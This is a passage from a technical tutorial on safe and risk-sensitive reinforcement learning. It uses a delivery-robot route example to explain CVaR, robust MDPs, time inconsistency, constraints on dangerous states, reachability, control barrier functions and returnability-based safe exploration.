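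This rule is pessimistic about the agent's own next choice but still averages over random outcomes. A robot that chooses once per episode has no next choice, so its estimate for LEDGE would settle around 9.8 whatever the value of $\beta$. The rule helps near a cliff because the worst next action there is to step off.

### Errors in the model

So far the worst case has meant the worst luck. It can also mean the worst error in the agent's model of the environment. A robust Markov decision process is one whose transition probabilities nobody knows exactly. The designers specify a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models that might be true, and the agent maximizes its expected return under the least favourable one:

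$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

Suppose that LEDGE is new and the robot has crossed it ten times without a fall. With 95% confidence, this shows that the chance of a fall is below about 26%. The lowest expected return in that range is 7.4, so a robust agent that knows the other routes would take CROWD, which averages 9. After fifty crossings without a fall, the upper limit is about 5.8% and the lowest expected return is 9.4. The robust agent now takes LEDGE and accepts the occasional fall, just as a risk-neutral agent would. Under Heger's criterion, LEDGE is worth 0 as long as a fall is possible, no matter how much data the robot collects.

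Robust methods therefore protect against ignorance of the true model. García and Fernández consider this ignorance a real danger in physical systems because learned models rest on scarce or noisy data and the environment may change during use. The guarantee fails if the true model lies outside the set $\mathcal{P}$, and if $\mathcal{P}$ is very large, the agent becomes as overcautious as Gaskett's.

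*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies the same idea to cases where designers cannot list every bad outcome beforehand. Its idealized agent maximizes the worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and a single parameter controls how large that set is. The agent has little reason to explore, because anything unfamiliar is likely to be terrible in at least one of the models.

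A milder approach weights the models by how plausible they are. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent averages over the worst share of plausible models instead of using only the worst one. The resulting pessimism shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data about halves it.

### The worst few percent of returns

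The same softening works for luck. García and Fernández describe another proposal by Heger from 1994, which ignores low returns if they occur with a probability below some level $\alpha$. In finance this is the value at risk (VaR), the return at the edge of the worst $\alpha$ share of runs:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : \Pr(R \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

The 5% VaR of LEDGE is 10, the highest of the four routes. Falls happen in only 2% of runs, so they lie below the 5% cutoff and don't affect the VaR. It would still be 10 if a fall returned −1,000. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) rejects VaR as the sole objective for this reason.

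Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of returns, so the size of the disasters does count:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\, d\beta$$

On LEDGE, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 2% that return 0 and another 3% that return 10. Their mean is $(0.02 \times 0 + 0.03 \times 10)/0.05 = 6$. Many papers define CVaR more simply as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR, but this is correct only for continuous distributions. On LEDGE every return is at or below 10, so the simpler formula gives 9.8.

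| Route | Worst return | 5% VaR | 1% CVaR | 5% CVaR | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGE | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| CROWD | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DETOUR | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CHUTE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ranking of the routes depends on the level $\alpha$. LEDGE is the worst route at 1% and the best at 20%, and it overtakes DETOUR at exactly 10%. CVaR equals the expected return at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

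Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain CVaR in another way that links it to robust methods. CVaR is the lowest expected return that a hypothetical opponent can bring about by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the largest multiplier is 20, which raises the chance of a fall from 0.02 to 0.4 and lowers the expected return to $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. CVaR gives no protection against a disaster that has zero probability in the model, because multiplying zero leaves it unchanged.

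An occasional tip makes DETOUR riskier as measured by variance but not by CVaR, since its 5% CVaR is 8 with or without the tip.

### Low returns and broken robots

At the 5% level, LEDGE has a CVaR of 6 and CROWD has a CVaR of 4, although CROWD has never damaged a robot. This is because CVaR depends only on returns. Half of CROWD's runs are slow trips through the square that return 4, so its worst 5% of runs average 4. LEDGE's worst 5% contain two falls for every three quick deliveries and average 6. A disaster that leaves the return high also does not lower CVaR, so the on-time version of CHUTE, which returns 9, would have the highest 5% CVaR of all.

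Designers can correct the comparison by penalizing falls. The penalty can be much smaller with the 5% CVaR than with the expected return, because falls count twenty times as much in the CVaR. If a fall returns $-k$, LEDGE's CVaR drops below CROWD's once $k$ exceeds 5, but its expected return drops below CROWD's only once $k$ exceeds 40.

Another fix is to leave the reward unchanged and take the CVaR of a separate cost signal that records harm. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both limit the mean cost of the costliest share of runs. If a wreck costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs is 0.4 for LEDGE, 1 for CHUTE and 0 for the two harmless routes, which now tie for safest. But with only these two possible costs,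 the figure is the failure probability divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. CVaR adds information beyond the failure probability when harms differ in size, for example if some runs scratch the robot and others wreck it.

Yang compared two ways of estimating the tail. One assumes total cost follows a bell curve, which is simple but may understate the cost in the tail. In LEDGE, for example, a bell curve with the same mean and variance puts the 5% CVaR of the cost at about 0.31 instead of 0.4. The other method estimates the shape of the distribution from data, and it produced more cautious behaviour. Yang reports that both controlled risk better than methods based on the expected cost.

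### Finding a policy with a high CVaR

A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev from 2000 turns CVaR into a search for a target $y$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_y \left\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(y - R,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below $y$. With $y = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected shortfall is 0.2 on LEDGE, 3 on CROWD, 2 on DETOUR and 7 on CHUTE. LEDGE is best for this target, with a score of $10 - 0.2/0.05 = 6$. With $y = 8$, DETOUR has no shortfall and scores 8. No other target gives any route a higher score, so DETOUR is the best route overall.

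In a task with many steps, the agent has to know how far it still is from the target. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding the reward collected so far to the state is enough. This turns the inner problem into an ordinary one, but with far more states and a very sparse reward. The agent receives nothing until the end of the run, when it is penalized for any shortfall.

Policy-gradient methods usually avoid the larger state. They sample a batch of runs, keep the worst $\alpha$ share and change the policy to make those runs less likely. This wastes most of the data. They also weight each kept run by how far its return falls below the batch's estimated VaR, so the policy does not change if the worst runs are all equally bad. For example, a new robot that picks among the four routes at random will usually take CHUTE several times in twenty runs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only the two worst runs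 count. If both returned 3, their weights are zero and the robot does not learn to avoid CHUTE.

Distributional methods use every run, because they estimate the whole distribution of the return. To learn the 5% quantile, for instance, the agent raises its estimate by 0.05 of a small step when a return is above it, and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a return is below. These adjustments balance when 5% of returns lie below the estimate. The CVaR is the average of the lowest quantiles, and Zhang and Weng used such estimates to constrain it. Even so, about two in three batches of twenty LEDGE runs contain no falls.

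Luo and Delage combine the two approaches. The CVaR equals the average of the VaRs at all levels below $\alpha$, so they can add that average to the objective without changing its aim. They learn the average with a step-by-step method that uses all the data. In their maze, each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 10, and one square on the shortest path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and twenty runs per update, failed to learn a reasonable policy because the worst runs were all alike. Another method, which caps high returns, performed well but did not always settle on the longer path that avoids the noise, while the new method always did. In a moon-landing task with $\alpha = 0.2$, landing on the right added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to a reward of 100, and only the new method came close to landing on the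 left every time.

These results are averages over ten training runs, and the only source of risk is added noise, as in the tests of the Gini deviation. Luo and Delage left out two simulated walking tasks because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what counted as risk-averse behaviour. They also do not establish whether the new part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

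In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Cao (2026) prove convergence for the CVaR of costs in a system that runs indefinitely, rather than the CVaR of a run's total cost. Their policy converges to a locally optimal one if one action is strictly better than the rest in each state and if learning enters a suitable neighbourhood late enough.

### Plans that look wrong halfway

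Suppose the main road is open on 95% of mornings, and the run then returns 12. On the other 5% it is closed, and the robot must choose between LEDGE and DETOUR. Before setting out, the robot looks for the policy with the highest 5% CVaR. The worst 5% of runs are those with a closed road, and their mean return is 9.8 with LEDGE and 8 with DETOUR, so the robot plans to take LEDGE if the road is closed.

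When the robot reaches the barrier, it recalculates. The 5% CVaR of the remaining return is 6 for LEDGE and 8 for DETOUR, so it now prefers DETOUR, even though its plan already allowed for everything it has learned since. This is time inconsistency, which *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) describes as a strategy being optimal for tomorrow when constructed today, but no longer optimal when considered tomorrow. Expected return avoids this problem because the average of the averages on each branch is the overall average. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) points out that this rule fails for CVaR, so a computer cannot simply work backwards from the end.

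Both calculations are correct. For the owner of the delivery service, LEDGE improves the worst twentieth of all mornings and adds only one fall per thousand runs, but for somebody responsible for the robot at the barrier, the chance that it falls is one in fifty.

One remedy is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, which is called dynamic CVaR, as opposed to the static CVaR of the whole return. In the closed-road example, dynamic CVaR is 6 for LEDGE and 8 for DETOUR, so the plan and the later choice agree. But the number is harder to interpret, because it describes the worst 5% of crossings on the worst 5% of mornings, or one run in 400. After ten such steps it would describe about one run in ten trillion. Dynamic CVaR can thus unintentionally approach the worst-case criterion. In a cost-based example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the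 static CVaR at 50% is 3 and the dynamic one is 4, which is the cost of the worst possible run. The choice of measure can also change the policy. In a small problem in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best actions are to move up and then down under static CVaR, but up twice under dynamic CVaR.

The alternative is to keep static CVaR and have the robot stick to its plan. The robot then has to track either the reward collected so far or a running risk level. This level rises from 5% to 100% at the barrier, because the opponent has already used the full multiplier of 20 on the closed road. CVaR at 100% is the mean, so the robot following the plan chooses LEDGE.

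In 2015 Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this running level. It was meant to produce a single policy that would be optimal for every starting level, and many later methods relied on it until Hau and colleagues found a counterexample in 2023. Godbout and Durand explain the failure with the same example. In one state the agent has three actions, and the best one changes when the starting level passes 0.375 and again when it passes 0.6875. But starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a running level of 0.5 in that state, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation.

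Godbout and Durand also prove that when the algorithm's value for a policy is wrong, it is always too high. A user who relies on this value may therefore think the worst runs are better than they are. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

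## Safety as staying out of dangerous regions

Variance and CVaR both depend only on the return, so neither reflects a crash that the reward leaves out. Designers can instead list the states that the agent must not enter and limit the chance that it enters one. These states form the dangerous region, which need not appear in the reward.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue for this with a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to let the same number also reflect the cost of an explosion, for example when people could die. They therefore mark some states as error states, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter. A run ends as soon as the agent reaches one. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the probability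 that the agent ever enters the set $\Phi$ of error states:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \Pr(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s)$$

This is the failure probability listed for the four routes. The agent then looks for the highest expected return among policies whose risk is at most a threshold $\omega$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_\pi(s_0) \le \omega$$

With $\omega = 0$, only CROWD and DETOUR are feasible, and the agent picks CROWD because its average return is 9 and DETOUR's is 8. CROWD also has a variance of 25, the highest of the four routes. A designer who defines safety as having no wrecks would therefore choose a different route from one who defines it as having steady returns.

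Choosing randomly between routes causes fewer problems here than under a cap on variance. The failure probability of a mixture is the average of the failure probabilities of the policies in it, so mixing two feasible policies always gives another feasible one. Mixing can also help when one route is not feasible alone, as with LEDGE when $\omega = 0.01$. A robot that tosses a coin between LEDGE and CROWD has a failure probability of exactly 0.01, which is feasible, and an expected return of 9.4.

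### Weighing risk against return

Geibel and Wysotzki look for a good policy by maximizing a weighted score, $\xi J(\pi) - \rho_\pi$. They start with a small weight $\xi$ on the return and raise it until the risk exceeds the threshold. Of the four routes, CROWD scores highest when $\xi$ is positive but below 0.025, and LEDGE does above that. The search therefore stops at CROWD if the threshold is 1% and continues to LEDGE if it is 5%. The method looks only for policies without random choices, so it misses the coin toss, which has a return of 9.4. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies for such problems are generally randomized, and they call their algorithm heuristic.

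Geibel and Wysotzki applied their learning algorithm to a simulated tank that receives random inflows and feeds a distillation column. The column works best if the outflow from the tank stays close to a specified value, so the reward depends on the outflow. A state is an error state if the tank's level or the concentrations of the substances in it are outside their permitted intervals. An earlier solution required linear equations for the tank and a bell-shaped distribution for the random inputs. The learning algorithm needed neither, and Geibel and Wysotzki report that it controlled the tank successfully, although they cannot guarantee convergence when the states are continuous.

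The tank shows why Geibel and Wysotzki wanted a measure separate from the return. A controller that always keeps the outflow at the specified value has a perfect return on every run, with zero variance and the best possible CVaR, even if the random inflows make the tank overflow. In a small grid world, they similarly found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible. The worst-case criterion couldn't distinguish between policies there either, because they all had the same worst outcome.

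### One entry, many visits, discounted visits

Suppose that an agent has a 0.001 chance of being in the dangerous region at each of 1,000 steps, independently of the other steps, and that the run continues after a visit. The chance that it stays out for the whole run is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, so the failure probability is about 63%. The expected number of visits is $1000 \times 0.001 = 1$. If each visit counts for less the later it happens, with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected total is

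$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t \times 0.001 \approx 0.1$$

These three numbers describe the same behaviour, but with a limit of 0.5 this agent would fail on either of the first two measures and pass on the third.

The failure probability can never exceed the expected number of visits. To see why, let $N$ be the number of visits in a run, and let $I$ be 1 if there is at least one visit and 0 if there is none. Then $I \le N$ in every run, because a run with no visits has $I = N = 0$ and a run with one or more has $I = 1 \le N$. The same must be true of the averages:

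$$\Pr(\text{at least one visit}) = \mathbb{E}[I] \le \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_t \Pr(s_t \in \Phi)$$

This is the union bound, which is useful in practice because it doesn't require the steps to be independent. For example, keeping the chance of danger at each step below one in 100,000 is enough to keep the failure probability below 1% over 1,000 steps.

The bound can be very loose. An agent that enters the region in 1% of runs and then stays for 100 steps has an expected number of visits of 1, and so does an agent that enters exactly once in every run, but their failure probabilities are 1% and 100%. The bound is exact if the first entry ends the run, since $N$ is then 0 or 1. Geibel and Wysotzki use this fact to write the risk as an expected sum that ordinary learning methods can estimate. They add a second, undiscounted signal that is 1 when the agent first enters an error state and 0 at every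 other step, so its expected total is the failure probability. Geibel's earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, also combines a discounted return with an undiscounted risk.

Discounting the second signal would be a mistake in most safety problems. If a policy is certain to cause an explosion at step 500, the discounted total is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. A discount factor of 0.99 amounts to assuming that each run has a 1% chance of ending at every step, so that it lasts about 100 steps on average. For a plant that runs for 1,000 steps, this assumption leaves most of the danger uncounted. A limit on discounted visits still limits the probability of failure, but to guarantee a probability below 1% over 1,000 steps, designers would have to set the limit at about 0.0000004.

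Even without discounting, the failure probability depends on the length of a run. LEDGE's failure probability is 2% if a run is one delivery and about 64% if a run is fifty deliveries along the ledge. A threshold on the failure probability therefore means little unless the designers also specify how long a run is.

### Danger that the agent can no longer avoid

An agent outside the labeled states is not necessarily safe, because it may already be unable to avoid entering one later. A car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If there is a wall 30 metres ahead and no room to steer around it, the car has not yet entered a dangerous state, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if the driver brakes fully from now on.

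In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. A state is supercritical if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action is fatal or could lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. Suppose the driver decides once a second whether to brake fully or coast. At 20 m/s, the state is supercritical if the wall is less than 40 metres away. Between 40 and 60 metres it is critical, because coasting for another second would leave less than 40 metres. At 60 metres or more, it is safe.

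Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks, down to a small minimum, when the fuel is below 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below $-1$ is fatal.

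Some states in the simulation have a high reward even though damage is already unavoidable, so an agent that watched only the current reward would get no useful warning. At a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 5, the formulas give a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the average that the optimal policy earns. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 9 and then to 15.3, with rewards of 0.1 and $-6.3$. At this fuel level, the reward becomes fatal only when the humming exceeds about 10.9, but the controller can no longer prevent damage once the humming exceeds about 0.41.

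The states from which the agent can still avoid danger form a set that we can define exactly. A state belongs to it if some policy, started there, is certain to stay out of the dangerous region forever. With a known model and finitely many states, a computer can find this set by elimination. It starts with all states outside the dangerous region:

$$K_0 = \{s : s \notin \Phi\}$$

It then repeatedly removes every state in which each action could lead outside the current set:

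$$K_{i+1} = \{s \in K_i : \text{some action has all its possible next states in } K_i\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the set is complete. The agent can stay in it forever by choosing, in each state, an action that kept that state from being removed. No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the set.

This is a simple form of reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can or must reach. For continuous systems, engineers usually compute a margin instead of a yes-or-no answer. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the dangerous region, counted as negative inside it. The best margin that the agent can keep in the future satisfies

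$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The agent can avoid danger if $V(s)$ is positive. If chance affects the next state, the formula uses the worst possible $s'$. Hans and colleagues use an equation of this form to learn a backup policy, with the lowest future reward in place of the distance.

Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states, and one with six has a trillion. The result also depends on the model. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, and a computation based on 5 m/s² would classify some states as safe from which the car can't stop in time.

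### Control barrier functions

If the full computation is too expensive, engineers may be able to write down a smaller safe set and prove that the agent can stay inside it. A control barrier function $h$ is a function that is at least zero on such a set and negative outside. For every state in the set, there must be an available action that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ decrease while it is large, but only ever more slowly as it approaches zero. At $h = 0$ it may not decrease at all. An agent that always obeys the condition and starts in the set will never leave it.

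For the car, a suitable function is the distance $d$ to the wall minus the car's stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/10$, where $v$ is the speed. If the car brakes at a rate $u$, then $h$ changes at a rate of $-v + vu/5$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition becomes $u \ge 5 - h/8$. At 80 metres from the wall, $h$ is 40 and the car does not need to brake. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A filter between the agent and the brakes can enforce this by replacing any weaker braking with the required minimum, leaving the agent free to choose everything else.

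The distance alone does not work as a barrier function. It is positive at 30 metres, but a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot satisfy the condition there because braking changes its speed only gradually. This is why the definition requires an available action for every state in the set, and why finding a valid function is the hard part. A badly chosen function may also certify a much smaller set than necessary, which keeps the agent safe but rules out routes it could have used. The guarantee requires an accurate model, as reachability analysis does.

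### Safety as a property of policies

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that safety is a property of policies rather than states, so finding the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest does not work. In their first counterexample, one policy takes the actions a, a, b, a, b, a, b and so on, and is safe at a level of 0.8, meaning the agent has at least an 80% chance of being able to return to its starting state. Another policy takes action a once and then always takes action c, and is certain to end in a state it cannot escape. Both policies begin with action a in the same state and both pass through state B, so we cannot call either that action or state B safe or unsafe.

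How often a policy uses a risky action also matters. Suppose a plank has a 10% chance of breaking each time a robot crosses it. A policy that crosses once has a 10% chance of failure, which may be acceptable. A policy that keeps crossing has a 90% chance of failure within 22 crossings. A list of permitted actions can't allow the first policy and forbid the second, because it either includes the crossing or leaves it out.

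The argument applies only if the designers accept some risk. If they accept none, a list works, because an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the avoidable set is harmless however often it is repeated. The argument also does not refute Geibel and Wysotzki, who label states but compute the risk of a whole policy. Under their approach, the designers would label only the bottom of the drop below the plank, and the policy would determine the number of crossings.

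### The ability to get home

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that, with a chosen probability, keep it able to return to its home state, so their own definition of safety requires no list of hazards. Many exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment, as they put it informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who enters a valley without a lift cannot ski back up.

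Let $s_0$ be the home state and $\pi_o$ the outbound policy, which the agent follows until somebody recalls it at a random time $T$. From then on, it follows a return policy $\pi_r$. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities $P$, but has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over what they might be. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

$$\exists\, \pi_r: \quad \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}^P_{s_0, \pi_o}\left[\Pr\nolimits^P(\text{reach } s_0 \mid \text{start at } S_T,\ \text{follow } \pi_r)\right] \ge \delta$$

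The formula starts with the chance of reaching home from $S_T$, the state the agent is in when it is recalled. It averages this chance over the states the agent might be in at that point, and then over the models that might be true. In the simplest version, the agent is recalled with a fixed probability $1 - \gamma$ at each step. A helicopter that uses only 0.98-safe policies has a 98% chance of landing safely when the experimenters end the test.

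This property is returnability. Suppose the recall comes after a delivery and the robot can always walk home along the detour. LEDGE has a returnability of 0.98, CROWD and DETOUR have 1, and CHUTE has 0. If the only way home from LEDGE is back along the ledge, its returnability drops to $0.98^2$, about 0.96. If the crash wrecks the doomed car, its returnability is already 0 at 30 metres from the wall, so detecting unavoidable danger doesn't require a separate computation.

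Moldovan and Abbeel use counterexamples to show why two details of the definition matter. The first is that the return policy must be the same for all models. A weaker condition would require only that every likely model has some return policy of its own. In the counterexample, the agent can travel from its start to state B and knows that a way back exists. However, the way back leads through state U in one model and through state L in the other, and the models are equally likely. The trip is perfectly safe under the weaker condition, but if a wrong choice cannot be undone, an agent that has to guess will get home only half of the time.

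The other counterexample shows that the agent cannot average the models and plan as if the average were true. For example, a gate may be either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the gate with a probability of one half, so ten pushes would succeed with a probability of 99.9%. In reality, if the first push fails, all the others will too, so the chance of getting through remains 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel raise this objection to earlier methods, including the one by Hans and colleagues, which assess safety using the best estimate of the environment without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

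### Hardness and a cautious approximation

Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether $\delta$-safe policies exist. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x or y or not z". To get home, the agent has to pass each clause in turn by going through one of three states, one for each term in the clause. It can leave a state only if the matching term is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely, so it has a chance of getting home if and only if some combination satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for deciding whether a safe policy exists would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

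The construction has two limitations. First, the agent can stay at home, which is always safe, so the proof shows only that checking a given trip is hard. Second, if only one combination of values for twenty variables satisfies the clauses, a fixed path home works with a probability of about one in a million, far below any safety level a designer would request. Still, the result shows that no fast method can be exact in every case.

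Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the averaged model after all, with transition probabilities $\bar P$, but adds a correction for uncertainty to each step:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s'|s,a) - \bar P(s'|s,a)\right)\right]$$

The correction is never positive, and it is zero if the agent knows the effects of the action exactly. (The conference version of the paper prints "max" for "min" in the theorem, though not in the algorithm. Only the version with "min" gives the lower bound that the proof needs.)

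One of their grid worlds shows how the correction works. The agent can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. It is considering a move east, after which the only way back crosses a square of unknown height. One of the five equally likely heights would block the way, so the true chance of getting back is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so it seems certain to get back. The correction subtracts $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for each attempt. The averaged model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the corrected chance is $1 - 1.25 \times 0.32 = 0.6$. This is below the true value, as it should be, and agrees with their experiment, in which the agent makes the move only if the required level is 0.6 or lower. Because the correction is cautious, an agent with a required level of 0.7 would refuse the move even though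 it is safe enough.

The next stage of the algorithm finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home from each state. The last stage finds an outbound policy that earns the most reward, including bonuses for visiting poorly known places, while keeping the corrected returnability at or above $\delta$. Standard linear programming solves both stages. The agent then takes one step, updates its belief with what it observed, and plans again.

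### A simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. The rover had a rough map from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps and was scored by how much the rover reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain.

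| Required returnability | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a required safety level of 0.98 learned more than twice as much, so the constraint did not hinder exploration on this terrain. Among the constrained rovers, though, those that took more risk learned more. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the averaged model without the correction did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the third counterexample matters in practice. A required level of 1 was impossible on this terrain.

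The comparison would look different in a landscape without traps, where the constraint could only slow the rover down. According to the printed algorithm, the rover treats its present position as home each time it plans, so the 0.98 level applies to each plan separately. Because the risks of successive plans can add up, the rover's chance of returning to its landing site after 15,000 steps may be below 98%.

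### Harm on the way and acts that cannot be undone

An agent that can return home may still do harm on the way. The formula depends only on whether the robot reaches $s_0$, so a robot that knocks somebody over in the square and then walks back to the depot counts as a success. A rover that damaged an instrument before returning would also count as a success.

One reply is to describe the state in more detail. If the state includes the health of the people in the square, a robot that has injured somebody can no longer return to the state it started in. But then it can't return after a successful delivery either, because the parcel is gone. Other useful acts, such as felling a tree or removing an appendix, are also irreversible. To permit such acts, the designers would have to accept a set of home states, such as all states in which the robot is back and undamaged and nobody is hurt, whether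 or not it still has the parcel. They would then be deciding which changes count as harm, which is much the same work as labeling dangerous states.

The definition also sets no time limit, so an agent satisfies it however long it takes to return. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can require a return within a fixed number of steps. It can also limit the chance of leaving a predefined safe set, and designers can combine these constraints at different levels. These constraints partly answer an objection by García and Fernández, who write that constrained criteria, including this one, do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also point out that a badly chosen threshold makes such a constraint too permissive or too restrictive.

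*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives experimental support for using both kinds of constraint together. The study simulated a rover in a 120 by 70 metre area at the same Martian coordinates. One version avoided unsafe states but did not check that it could return, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only that it could return, and its model classified every state as reachable. A method that required both safety and a way back explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without trying to enter the crater. The experiment covered only one small area, but each partial method failed as we would expect from its definition.

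### Who supplies the labels

Every method that limits the failure probability depends on which states somebody labels as dangerous, and a small change in the labels can reverse the result. If only the bottom of the drop is labeled dangerous, LEDGE has a failure probability of 2%. If the designers cautiously label the whole path along the drop as dangerous, LEDGE's failure probability becomes 100%, the same as CHUTE's.

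In the tank and the chemical plant, engineers can take the labels from known limits on level, concentration, temperature and pressure. Hans and colleagues instead label a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. This saves work, but it has the same weakness as variance and CVaR. With a threshold of 3.5, the four routes get the right labels, because a fall returns 0, CHUTE returns 3, and no harmless delivery returns less than 4. If the chute delivered on time for a return of 9, no threshold could mark it as fatal without also marking DETOUR, which returns 8.

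An agent could also learn the labels from experience, but only by entering the states it should avoid. It therefore needs some outside knowledge, which may come from other environments. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) describes a classifier that learns to recognize risky states during pre-training and then flags them in a new environment, where the agent commits far fewer violations. The classifier can be wrong if the new environment has a hazard unlike any in the old one.

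A more cautious approach is to treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations by a controller that works safely but not very well. The agent stores the states it has experienced, and its risk function is 0 for a state close to a stored one and 1 for any other:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the nearest stored state is closer than } \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

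The method does not need a list of hazards, but it assumes that the familiar region contains none. If the distance $\theta$ is too large, the robot may treat a spot beyond the edge of the ledge as familiar because it once walked safely a few centimetres away. If $\theta$ is too small, the robot treats harmless places as dangerous and keeps falling back on the mediocre controller. How far an agent can extend the familiar region without entering a dangerous state depends on what else it can assume about the environment, such as how abruptly safety can change from one place to the next.

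Even correct labels don't show how bad each harm is. If a scratched wheel and a wrecked robot are both labeled dangerous, they count as equally serious. If only the wreck is labeled, the agent may scratch its wheels on every delivery. To limit such damage without forbidding it, the designers have to record the amount of harm at each step.

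## Safety as a limit on expected cost

A cost signal is a second number, separate from the reward, that records how much harm each step does, such as 1 for a scratched wheel and 500 for a wrecked robot. The agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit $d$:

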